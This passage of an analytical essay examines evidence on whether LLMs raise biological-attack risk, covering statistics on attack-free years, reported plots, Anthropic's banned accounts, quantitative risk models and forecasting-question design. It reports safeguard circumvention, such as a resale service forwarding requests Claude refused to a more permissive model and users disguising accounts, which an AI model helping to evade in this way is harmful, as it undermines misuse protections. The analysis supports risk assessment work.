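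The search-engine argument has weakened. Ball reasoned that LLMs learn from internet data, so they should not be expected to produce scientific insights that nobody already had. Amodei had made a different claim, that models could supply knowledge people could not find by searching. The Virology Capabilities Test supports Amodei's claim, because models answer many questions that specialists cannot answer even with internet access.

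Sceptics can fairly move on to the next barrier if they also raise their estimate of the risk. Suppose a sceptic believes there are three independent barriers, each of which stops 90% of would-be attackers, so that one in 1,000 gets through. If LLMs remove the first barrier, one in 100 gets through. The sceptic may still think the risk is small, and may be right, but should now estimate it to be ten times as high. A sceptic who says "the real barrier is materials" and keeps the old estimate has moved the goalposts. Most sceptics never published an estimate, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether they have raised it.

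## What the absence of attacks shows

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that AI made possible. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is also no public evidence that an AI agent has, on its own, started a weapons project or released a pathogen. Sceptics can argue that the warnings were wrong, because chatbots have been in wide use for nearly four years, people have warned of attacks for most of that time, and none has come. The strength of this argument depends on how many attacks the warnings implied.

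### Four quiet years

If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Statisticians usually set the upper limit on λ at the rate that would give a 5% probability of seeing no attacks, which is about 3/*t*. For four years, that limit is 0.75 a year, or one attack every 16 months. Four years without an attack therefore rule out only higher rates than this, at the 95% confidence level.

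| Average rate of attacks | Probability of four quiet years | Quiet years needed to exclude the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year | 99% | 1,000 |
| 1.5% a year | 94% | 200 |
| 10% a year | 67% | 30 |
| One every two years | 14% | 6 |
| One a year | 2% | 3 |

Comparing two rates directly leads to the same conclusion. The first two rows use yearly probabilities of a large human-caused epidemic from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, without and with more capable AI. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% at the lower rate and 98.5% at the higher one. Four quiet years therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of (0.997/0.985)^4, or about 1.05, which would move someone from even odds to 51% confidence in it. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour the lower rate by a factor of ten, even though the higher rate means five times as many epidemics.

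Four years without an attack are strong evidence against a bold claim. If someone had predicted in late 2022 that chatbots would lead to an average of one attack a year, the probability of four years without one would have been about 2% under that prediction. That outcome is 54 times as probable if the yearly risk is 0.3%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the bold claim a probability of about 2%.

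The sceptic's argument therefore counts against warnings that implied frequent attacks, but few of the well-known ones did. Even Noahpinion's 10% chance of civilisation collapsing, if spread over ten years, is about 1% a year. At that rate, the chance of four years without a collapse is 96%.

### When the clock starts

Four years also overstates the relevant period, because most people were not warning about the early chatbots. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states that tests of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, "clearly showed" that they could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The company can't give the same assurance about its current models. For a warning about trained scientists, the relevant period may have started only this year.

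For a warning about novices, it is reasonable to start counting from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model that it could not clear of this risk. About 17 months have passed since then. If attacks occurred at an average rate of one a year, there would still be a 24% chance of seeing none in that time, so their absence does little to refute a claim of that rate. An attacker also needs time to prepare. One of 80,000 Hours' anonymous experts estimated that this would take two years. If so, a person who began with the best model of May 2025 would not be ready until May 2027.

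These are fair points, but they can be used to dismiss any evidence against a warning. If the waiting period restarts with each new model, and developers release new models every few months, no period without an attack will ever be long enough to count against the warning. People who issue warnings can avoid this by stating in advance which model starts the waiting period and how long an attacker would need.

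People who make such claims can also say how fast they expect the risk to grow. Suppose someone expects 0.05 attacks in 2023 and doubles that number every year, reaching 0.4 in 2026. The four-year total is 0.75, which gives a 47% chance of no attack. The same claim implies 0.8 attacks in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, so the chance of no attack in all six years is about 4%. A claim of rapid growth can therefore be consistent with the absence of attacks so far and still be seriously tested by the end of 2028.

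Safeguards also weaken any inference from the absence of attacks. If they stop 90% of attacks that would otherwise come at a rate of one a year, the chance of four years without an attack is 67%. But Claude's filters alone are unlikely to explain why there have been no attacks. In one of the cases that Anthropic disclosed, a service that resold access to Claude took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to another company's more permissive model.

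### A small record, counted in different ways

Historical attacks could supply a baseline, but sources give different totals. Writing for Transformer, Batalis counted fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history, while The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) gives "a few dozen" since 1970. The larger number covers the shorter period, so they must be counting different things. Neither source defines an attack, and the total depends on whether it includes failed releases and single-victim poisonings.

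Even with an agreed count, a change in the rate of attacks would take a long time to detect. Suppose small attacks have happened about once every two years, or twice every four years on average. If AI doubled the rate, the average would be four attacks in four years. Exactly two attacks in four years would be less than twice as likely at the old rate as at the doubled rate.

Counting people as well as years makes the record more informative. Universities in the United States award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history, in 2001, killed five people. If 200,000 biologists with doctorates have worked there throughout the 25 years since, that makes five million person-years without a mass killing. The 95% upper limit on the rate is then 3 in five million, or 0.6 attacks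 per million biologists per year.

This limit applies to the chance that a person who is able to attack will do so, which Amodei left uncertain. It is only partly reassuring. If AI gave ten million more people the same ability, and they were as willing as the biologists to use it, the limit would still allow six attacks a year. Most biologists also lack the particular skills and equipment for an attack, so fewer people are capable of one and the limit should be higher. People who complete a doctorate may also be less inclined to mass murder than the "disturbed loner" in Amodei's essay.

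### Attacks nobody hears about

The argument from absence covers only known attacks. An AI-enabled attack becomes known only if someone recognises it as deliberate, finds out that the attacker used AI and makes that public. If this happened for only half of all such attacks, the upper limit on their rate after four years without a known attack would double, from 0.75 to 1.5 a year. This correction matters for small attacks and failed ones. An attack that killed thousands would be hard to overlook, although investigators might never learn what part AI had played.

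Police do find and publicise the use of chatbots in other kinds of attack. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that the main suspect in the bombing of a California fertility clinic had used an AI program to research explosives, and that federal authorities obtained the chat records. It was the second such case that year, after officials said a soldier had used ChatGPT to help plan an explosion in Las Vegas. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's study *Tell me how to make a bomb* opens with a teenager arrested by police in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

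These cases make it less likely that a string of AI-enabled biological attacks has gone unreported. They also fit what the biosecurity practitioners Olvera interviewed believe, that people who want to cause harm usually choose simpler weapons.

Failed attempts and early enquiries are much easier to miss, because AI companies hold the evidence and may not share it. Digi24's *Arme biologice și otrăvuri după rețeta ChatGPT* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, which reported that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about making and using biological weapons and poisons after an update in the summer of 2025. OpenAI blocked accounts but did not report the requests to the police, and no American law required it to. Some of its employees reportedly thought a school pupil studying biology could have followed some of the answers.

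A request is weak evidence of a plot, since novelists, students and people testing the filters ask similar questions. OpenAI also has to find these requests among about 2.5 billion a day. If hundreds of people asked and no attack followed, there are at least two possible explanations: few of them intended one, or the answers didn't help enough. The number of requests alone can't show which is right. The difference matters for future models, because better answers would remove an obstacle only in the second case.

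### A plot with a chatbot in it

The best-documented biological plot involving AI comes from India. In November 2025 the anti-terrorism police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men, though The New York Times dates the doctor's arrest to August. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that India's National Investigation Agency accuses the men of planning to poison people in public places with a toxin, under the direction of handlers abroad linked to Islamic State. The doctor had allegedly turned his home into a laboratory. IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* notes that no court has yet tested the charges.

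A lead investigator told The New York Times that the doctor had used ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches to seek advice on his preparations. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had looked for information that was already online. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, draws on a private company's assessment of the plot, which found that the doctor had used a chatbot and ordinary search engines to research materials and suppliers. The police stopped him before he had isolated the toxin. The agency's account of the charges, as Hindustan Times reports it, does not mention AI.

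Whether this plot was "AI-enabled" depends on whether the term means that the plotter used AI or that AI helped him. The doctor apparently used AI, but nobody has shown that he got further with it than he would have with a search engine alone. Suppose half of all plotters now consult chatbots out of habit. Half of all plots would then involve AI even if it helped none of them, so counting such plots would mostly measure how popular chatbots are.

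The number of plots would be better evidence. Alexe cites an Indian defence institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. That is a little under one a year, so a single plot in 2025 is about what one would expect without AI. If AI raised the rate fivefold, the same ratio as between 0.3% and 1.5%, about a year of observation would typically be enough to favour one rate over the other by a factor of ten. If AI only doubled the rate, it would take seven to nine years.

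Counting plots is a much faster test than waiting for catastrophes, but it tests a narrower claim. An increase in crude toxin plots would reveal little about whether anyone could start a pandemic, and better police work alone could raise the count.

The doctor is also hard to classify. He had a medical degree, alleged accomplices and alleged foreign backers, so he was not the untrained lone attacker described in many warnings. But a doctor could easily count among the people with "basic technical backgrounds" whom Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers.

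In a second case, prosecutors in North Carolina charged a woman in 2025 with trying to poison her husband, who has since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped her plan it. Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* reports that the prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for lack of evidence. Even if the allegation were true, a crime against one person is far from what most people mean by a biological weapon.

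### Five cases at Anthropic

The closest thing to positive evidence about sophisticated users is five cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic chose them as examples of the most notable activity it had found, so they don't show how common such activity is. The company banned the accounts and did not name the countries or institutions.

| Case | Agent class | What Claude was used for | What the filters did |
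|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virus | A grant application linked to a military research institute; later, editing of research papers | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
| 2 | Virus | Several weeks of planning, data analysis and editing | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | Virus | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Did not block it |
| 4 | Toxins | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to optimise them, with medicines as the stated goal | Mostly did not intervene |
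| 5 | Toxins | Redesign of toxins on a computer, and progress reports | Mostly did not intervene |

The filters let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic designed them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Banning accounts had limited effect in the first case, where the people running the resale service were back within days.

Anthropic did not determine what any of the users intended. All were working scientists, and the company wrote that it does "not assert that they intended harm". The same research could lead to a vaccine or to a weapon. Anthropic based its suspicion on context, such as the link to a military institute, the disguised accounts, and a request in the fifth case to keep descriptions of the agents vague.

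Specialists thought this context could be innocent. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, who pointed out that the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. The American military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. Koblentz accepted that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons programme, but said it could equally mean that scientists want to use the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting round Anthropic's regional blocks.

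The regional blocks greatly weaken the evidence from disguise. Anthropic does not offer Claude in these users' countries, so a cancer researcher there would have to disguise an account just as a weapons scientist would. If nearly everyone in both groups does so, a disguised account is almost no evidence of weapons work. The vague descriptions in the fifth case are stronger evidence, since getting around a regional block does not require them, though ordinary confidentiality could also explain them.

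Anthropic answers that sophisticated actors deliberately make their work look harmless, and that many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme did not know its purpose. This is a good reason not to simply trust a stated medical goal. But it can make the suspicion of a weapon unfalsifiable if innocent-looking requests count as evidence for it as well as openly hostile ones. The records Koblentz would want to see, such as a researcher's publications and funding, could count for or against that suspicion.

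Some accounts of the cases went further than Anthropic's own. McPhillips wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that a 30-day search had found about 35 research efforts with "potentially concerning activity", but Anthropic had described most of them as ordinary civilian science. Gounder wrote that the scientist in the second case had been trying to make a virus better suited to spreading between people, but Anthropic had described research on how the virus adapts to mammals and believed that research was at a very early stage.

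None of the five cases supports the warning about a lone novice. They are more relevant to the claim that AI speeds up the work of trained scientists, some of whom may be serving a state. They are good evidence that such scientists want to use American models and will go to some trouble to get them, but poor evidence of uplift, because nobody compared the users' progress with what they would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic judged the help in the second case to be mainly clerical. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a scientist time, but a weapons programme is unlikely to fail for lack of that help.

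## What a fully specified threat claim contains

Whether a plot, a trial or a year without incident counts against a warning depends on what its author committed to beforehand. A checkable claim has to state nine things, which the table lists and compares with Nabi's warning that the next great biological threat may begin "on a laptop with a commercially available AI model".

| Field | What the claim has to state | What Nabi's warning states |
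|---|---|---|
| Actor | How many people, with what training | Nothing |
| Resources | Money, time and equipment | A laptop |
| Agent class | Toxin, non-contagious pathogen or contagious pathogen | Nothing |
| Casualties | The smallest number that counts, and a likely range | Only that the threat is great |
| Period | A first and a last day | Only that it comes next |
| Model and access | Which models, with or without safeguards | A model on commercial sale |
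| Baseline | What the attacker would have without the model | Nothing |
| Probability | A number, with a range around it | Only that it may happen |
| Lowering observation | Which result would reduce the probability, and by how much | Nothing |

None of the fields asks for a method, and a broad answer is usually safe to publish. With invented numbers, the warning could read:

*From the start of 2027 to the end of 2031, there is a 2% probability (90% range 0.3% to 8%) that a group of up to four science graduates without professional laboratory experience, with less than $50,000 and at most a year to prepare, will kill between 1,000 and 100,000 people, or more, with a contagious pathogen, using an LLM on public sale with its safeguards on. If such groups had only the internet and no LLMs, the probability would be 0.5%. The 2% would fall to 1% if a trial with at least 500 such graduates in each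 group found that the LLM raised completion of an agreed set of harmless laboratory tasks by less than a quarter.*

The range shows how far the author thinks better evidence could move the estimate. Five years without an attack would barely move it, because that outcome has a 98% chance under the claim. The claim is therefore testable mainly through the trial. If the LLM helped less than expected in the trial, the estimate would halve rather than fall to 0.5%, because the trial covers only the laboratory work and the LLM might still help with other stages.

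The rewritten claim is also much narrower than the original because it leaves out states, toxins and models without safeguards. Someone worried about those needs separate claims with their own numbers.

### Describing the attacker

The actor and resources fields are the hardest to fill in consistently, because words such as "novice" and "well-resourced" mean different things to different companies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a standard form with six attributes: skill with AI models, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers, which range from under $1,000 to over $10 million for money and from under 24 hours to more than six months for time.

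Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that they vary widely in detail. Magic, which builds AI for programming, describes one possible cyberattacker as a person with three months, $1 million and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe the attacker at all. A standard form would at least make such gaps visible. Zhang compares the form to the plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

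The form also exposes mismatches between a threat and its test. The attacker in Anthropic's 2025 threshold had up to a year, which is in Zhang's top tier for time. Participants in the company's planning trial had up to two days, which is in the second of five tiers. The trial can't show whether the gain from an LLM would be larger or smaller over a year. People without one would have more time to catch up, but the model could also help with one setback after another.

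The six attributes allow 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test. Anterola and colleagues instead use four tiers: a novice with a basic science education, a semi-skilled person with roughly a master's degree, an expert team with a laboratory, and a state programme. These tiers are easier to use, but a rich group without skilled members doesn't clearly fit any of them. Both schemes describe only what attackers can do, so a claim still needs an estimate of how many such people would try.

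Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses three broader fields: the threat source, the capability that enables the harm, and the environment where people use the model. Its researchers tested models' biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which mainly provides evidence about capability. They could not rule out that most of the models had reached an early-warning level, and wrote that any further claim would require detailed threat modelling.

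### Attempts, success and harm

Once the fields contain numbers, they can be combined. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as a product of three quantities, and Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biology:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success.

The probability of success is itself the product of the chances of passing each stage:

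P(success) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ.

Suppose an attack has four stages, there are two attempts a year, and each successful one kills 10,000 people. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Planning | Acquisition | Production | Delivery | P(success) | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 60 |
| AI helps with planning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0054 | 108 |
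| AI also helps with production | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0108 | 216 |

The 60 deaths are an average. In more than 99% of years nobody would die, and in the rest at least 10,000 people would.

Perfect help with planning could at most double the risk, while help with production could raise it up to tenfold. AI can also increase the number of attempts. If an LLM made the work look feasible to twice as many people, the last figure would double to 432 without any individual attacker becoming more capable.

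A fully specified claim also states how people get access to the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a factor that is 1 for a model open to the public through its developer's service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights. They chose these values themselves, so the factor shows where evidence about safeguards would enter the calculation but is not itself evidence about them.

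Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is correct only if each probability describes attackers who have already passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each stage is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. The true rate of passing both stages is 41%, because most attackers who reach the second stage are skilled, which raises the pass rate there to 82%. Someone who estimates each stage for an average attacker will therefore underestimate the risk.

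A simple product also comes out too low when a stage has more than one route. If its 0.2 covers only one route, and a second, independent route works 15% of the time, an attacker who can try both has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.2) × (1 − 0.15) = 0.32

of passing the stage. In the "no AI" case, this alone raises the overall probability from 0.003 to 0.0048. The gain is smaller if the same obstacle blocks both routes, and it disappears if choosing one route rules out the other and the attacker already picks the better one. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a difficult stage protects less than a simple product suggests wherever attackers have substitutes. How many substitutes there are remains a matter of expert judgement.

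### Six steps to an estimate

The formula does not say where the numbers come from. Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, set out a procedure with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of passing each stage and the harm from a success.
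3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, usually its scores on standard tests.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change for models that reach different scores.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty through to the final estimate.

Even the first step involves a lot of selection. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues use lists that would give 560 combinations, and keep only a few that are plausible and representative.

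At the fifth step, the experts suppose that a specific test task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the chance that a given attacker with this model would pass a given stage. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

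Murray and colleagues also checked whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert, they secretly altered three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. He disputed all three. This suggests that he was reading critically, but he was only one expert, and his silence about the other nine does not show that they were right.

The procedure's main advantage is that it produces numerical predictions, which can be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is much harder to falsify than a prediction of ten times as much. If a model of cybercrime predicts a tenfold rise and yearly losses stay flat, something is wrong with the model. This test works less well for biology, because nobody would notice a tenfold rise in the annual probability of an attack from 0.01% to 0.1%.

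*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the six steps to cyberattacks. According to Anterola and colleagues, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of its nine scenarios, which shows how much work the full procedure takes even where data are plentiful.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI goes furthest in applying this kind of calculation to biology. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti asks what would follow if a randomised trial found that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a complex virus in a laboratory, and an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory.

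His model has six parameters: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share who could get past the operational obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He draws on case studies, comparisons with other fields, interviews and a survey.

| Estimate | Without the AI advance | With it, and no new safeguards |
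|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out the work | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 | 8,000 |

In Righetti's model, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold. This is because most of the newly capable people lack a doctorate in laboratory biology, and he assumes that they are less likely to try than those who have one. He also assumes that AI would double the share of graduates who try. Readers who disagree can enter their own figures in an online version of the model.

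The claim covers nearly every field in the list, but it has no calendar date. It applies whenever AI passes the two tests. Active Site's trial provides evidence on the first test, although its harmless tasks only resembled the work Righetti has in mind. The 95% interval for the LLM's effect on completion of the core tasks extends to a gain of about seven percentage points, so a ten-point gain from mid-2025 models is unlikely. Those models had therefore probably not created the situation Righetti describes. The result does not refute his 1% estimate, which concerns what would happen after such a gain.

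### Why cyber risk got a threshold and biology did not

Anterola and colleagues wanted a minimum threshold that every AI company could share and outsiders could check. For cyber risk, they proposed one based on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model crosses the threshold if its rate of completing the whole attack is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed it in six of ten.

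Anterola and colleagues' statistical rule is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, but it doesn't. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, and one success in ten runs already puts the lower end at about 0.25%, because any success rules out a success rate of zero. The rule would work if the lower end had to exceed a positive rate, such as 5%.

For biology, Anterola and colleagues decline to set a threshold. They look for an indicator that meets three conditions: the best models still score well below the maximum, other organisations have validated it, and it covers an attack from end to end. No existing indicator meets all three.

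| Indicator | Room for higher scores? | Widely validated? | End to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Long written questions about planning | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's trials with experts | Yes | No, only Anthropic runs them | Nearly, according to Anterola and colleagues |

"Nearly" overstates the result, since those trials scored written protocols that nobody carried out. The gap will be hard to close because nobody can safely rehearse an entire biological attack, whereas a security team can let a model attack a mock network from start to finish without hurting anyone. Researchers have to test harmless substitutes for separate stages and then estimate how the results combine.

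Researchers also can't check the estimates against past events. Cyber researchers have records of breaches, complaints and losses. These are far from exact. One estimate of the yearly global damage from cybercrime is $500 billion, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. But a badly wrong model would eventually conflict with the records. In biology, Anterola and colleagues put the number of sophisticated modern attacks at effectively zero, so the chance of completing one and the harm it would do are both hypothetical. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of attacks sets only an upper limit on the risk.

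However, Anterola and colleagues say the cyber threshold would stand even if the damage estimates changed, because it rests on models having begun to complete the simulated attack. The lack of a suitable test is therefore a bigger problem for biology than the lack of a formula.

They describe what a biological threshold could look like. Experts would estimate AI's effect at each stage, and a simulation would combine the estimates. The threshold would apply if the simulated chance of success rose by more than a set ratio, such as two, "at the 90th percentile", with the gains concentrated at the stages that now stop attackers. Read literally, this means that only one simulation in ten has to show a doubling. Experts who knew little would give wide ranges, and their uncertainty alone could trigger the threshold. That may be a reasonable precaution, but a company would need to know whether evidence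 of danger or a lack of evidence had triggered it.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

A calculation can make guesses look like measurements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. Participants doubted that the available data justified very detailed models, which can give "a false sense of accuracy" when small changes in poorly supported assumptions greatly change the result.

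Reporting the overall probability in the four-stage example as 0.003, without a range, would hide how quickly errors build up. Suppose each stage's probability could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the overall figure is uncertain by a factor of about four in each direction. If one expert has misjudged every barrier in the same way, the factor is 16, and the true figure could be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.048.

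Errors of this second kind are a serious possibility. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification, although an LLM that is good at one stage of an attack is likely to be good at others. Estimating the connections between parameters is laborious, since a model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and a model with ten parameters has 45.

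A common argument for putting numbers on a threat claim is that it helps people find where they disagree. Two experts who both call the risk "serious" may have estimates that differ a hundredfold without knowing it, while others may argue about whether the risk is serious only because they disagree about how many people would attempt an attack. Once they fill in the same model, they can find the parameter they disagree about, as Sharkey and Montague did when they estimated how many Americans could misuse viral genomes. Jackson and colleagues extend this to comparing models with different structures, where differences in the results show which assumptions matter most.

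This reply justifies publishing the parts of a calculation, but publishing them does not make the total accurate. GovAI's report cites two analysts of nuclear terrorism who reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. The eleven experts and forecasters who checked Righetti's work did give figures close to his, but they had seen his analysis and may have anchored on it. A better test would be to have separate groups estimate the same parameters without seeing his analysis.

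Some results hold despite large errors. In the four-stage example, AI's help with planning and production makes success 3.6 times as likely whether there are two attempts a year or 200. Jackson and colleagues argue that models can be useful if the same safeguard reduces risk most in all of them, even when their estimates of the risk differ.

Other decisions depend on the level of risk, so the width of the range matters. With the invented costs used earlier, the cheap filter was worth its cost if the yearly risk exceeded one in 50,000, and the expensive law was worth its cost if the risk exceeded one in 50. Righetti's range with advanced AI lies entirely above the first figure and includes the second, so even an estimate this vague would justify the filter, though it would leave the law in dispute.

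## Turning the risk into forecasting questions

People who disagree about the risk can still agree on a forecasting question if they will all accept the answer. Such a question is called resolvable. It defines an event, sets a clear deadline, names the source that will be used to decide the answer, and includes rules for doubtful cases. "Will there be AI-enabled bioterrorism by 2030?" doesn't define the event, name a source, include rules for doubtful cases, or make clear whether 2030 itself counts. The last column of the table shows one way to fix these problems.

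| Element | "AI-enabled bioterrorism by 2030" | A version that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Could be a plot, a hoax or a single poisoning | An attacker not working for a state deliberately releases a pathogen or toxin, and at least ten people die within 180 days |
| Role of AI | Could mean that the attacker used AI or needed it | The attacker got technical help from an LLM in making or releasing the agent, whether or not they needed it |
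| Date | Could end with 2029 or with 2030 | Release between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 |
| Source | None | A court judgment or a published official investigation, by the end of 2033 |
| Doubtful cases | No rule | Foiled plots do not count. Three referees, named in advance, settle disputes by majority. If an attack happens but no source establishes the role of AI, nobody is scored |

Manifold, a site where people bet play money, has a question called *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, in which "by 2030" means by the end of 2029. Someone could also argue under the original wording that the doctor arrested in Gujarat already made the answer "yes". He would not count under the new version because the police stopped him.

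Even careful definitions leave odd cases to settle. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a bet on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power. The rules counted his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which might have included being stuck in a lift for half an hour. The betting exchange Kalshi has a staff member with good judgement decide such cases. The three referees in the table have the same job.

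One vague verb can affect a forecast more than any edge case. Manifold's *Will an AI system design a pathogen* is about whether an AI-designed pathogen will lead the World Health Organization to declare an emergency "of some sort" by July 2030. One commenter gave a 20% chance that AI designs a pathogen unaided and a 90% chance that it does so with significant human input. They also gave a 10% chance that the pathogen escapes and a 50% chance that it then spreads enough to cause an emergency. Multiplied together, these estimates give 1% if "design" means unaided design and 4.5% if it allows significant human input. Traders had put the probability at 21%, but we can't tell from that figure which meaning they had in mind.

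The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) is a more careful question, open until 1 January 2030. It covers engineered organisms that cause widespread disease in people, animals or plants, by accident or on purpose. A "yes" requires that at least two listed sources declare that people engineered the organism, or that whoever was responsible credibly admits it. The organisers expect the forensic evidence to fall short of proof, so they will accept a finding that an engineered origin is "highly likely". They exclude findings about COVID-19 because that pandemic began before the question opened.

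These rules would settle most disputes, but they leave out much of what the warnings are about. They do not mention AI, and they exclude organisms that already exist in the same form outside laboratories, so a terrorist could grow and release a natural pathogen without changing the answer.

### Proving that AI made the difference

Adding AI to the rules is hard because, as in the Gujarat case, evidence that an attacker used AI does not show that it helped. If the attacker ran the model on their own computer, investigators would need that computer to establish that AI was used at all. Even if AI did help, the attack might have succeeded without it, and investigators cannot settle that from the record of a single case.

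Suppose that 30 attackers succeed with an LLM's help, and that 20 of them would have succeeded without it. AI then caused ten of the attacks, but investigators can't tell which ten. Without further evidence, the chance that any given attacker needed AI is one in three. A court that applied the standard "more likely than not" to each case separately would therefore never blame AI. In general, if AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by *r* and prevents none, it causes a fraction 1 − 1/*r* of them, which is more than half only when *r* is greater than two.

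One Manifold question covers any incident that kills at least 1,000 people by the end of 2035, but it requires an official body or major news organisation to report that AI was "a primary cause" and not just a minor factor. An AI model that made attacks 50% more common could add many deaths without meeting that test.

The version in the table requires only that the attacker used an LLM for technical help. That is much easier to establish, but a "yes" would not show uplift. Forecasters can avoid the problem by leaving AI out of the event they forecast. They estimate the probability of any human-caused epidemic, then estimate it again assuming AI has reached a stated level of ability. The difference between the two estimates indicates how much they think AI affects the risk, and nobody has to reconstruct how a particular attacker worked.

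### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* used this design in 2025. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, invited because they had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had doctorates. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, first as things stood and then under thirteen scenarios about what LLMs could do and several about safeguards.

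| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a known contagious virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI risk specialists, notes that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The Forecasting Research Institute got similar results from its superforecasters, so this tendency among experts does not explain the fivefold rise here.

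The figures cover more than bioterrorism, because "human-caused" includes laboratory accidents, as the Forecasting Research Institute explained in a later survey. The figures are also hard to compare with other estimates. Righetti's 0.15% a year without advanced AI is numerically close to the experts' 0.3%, but his report for GovAI covers only attacks by up to five people and sets the threshold for an epidemic at 10,000 deaths.

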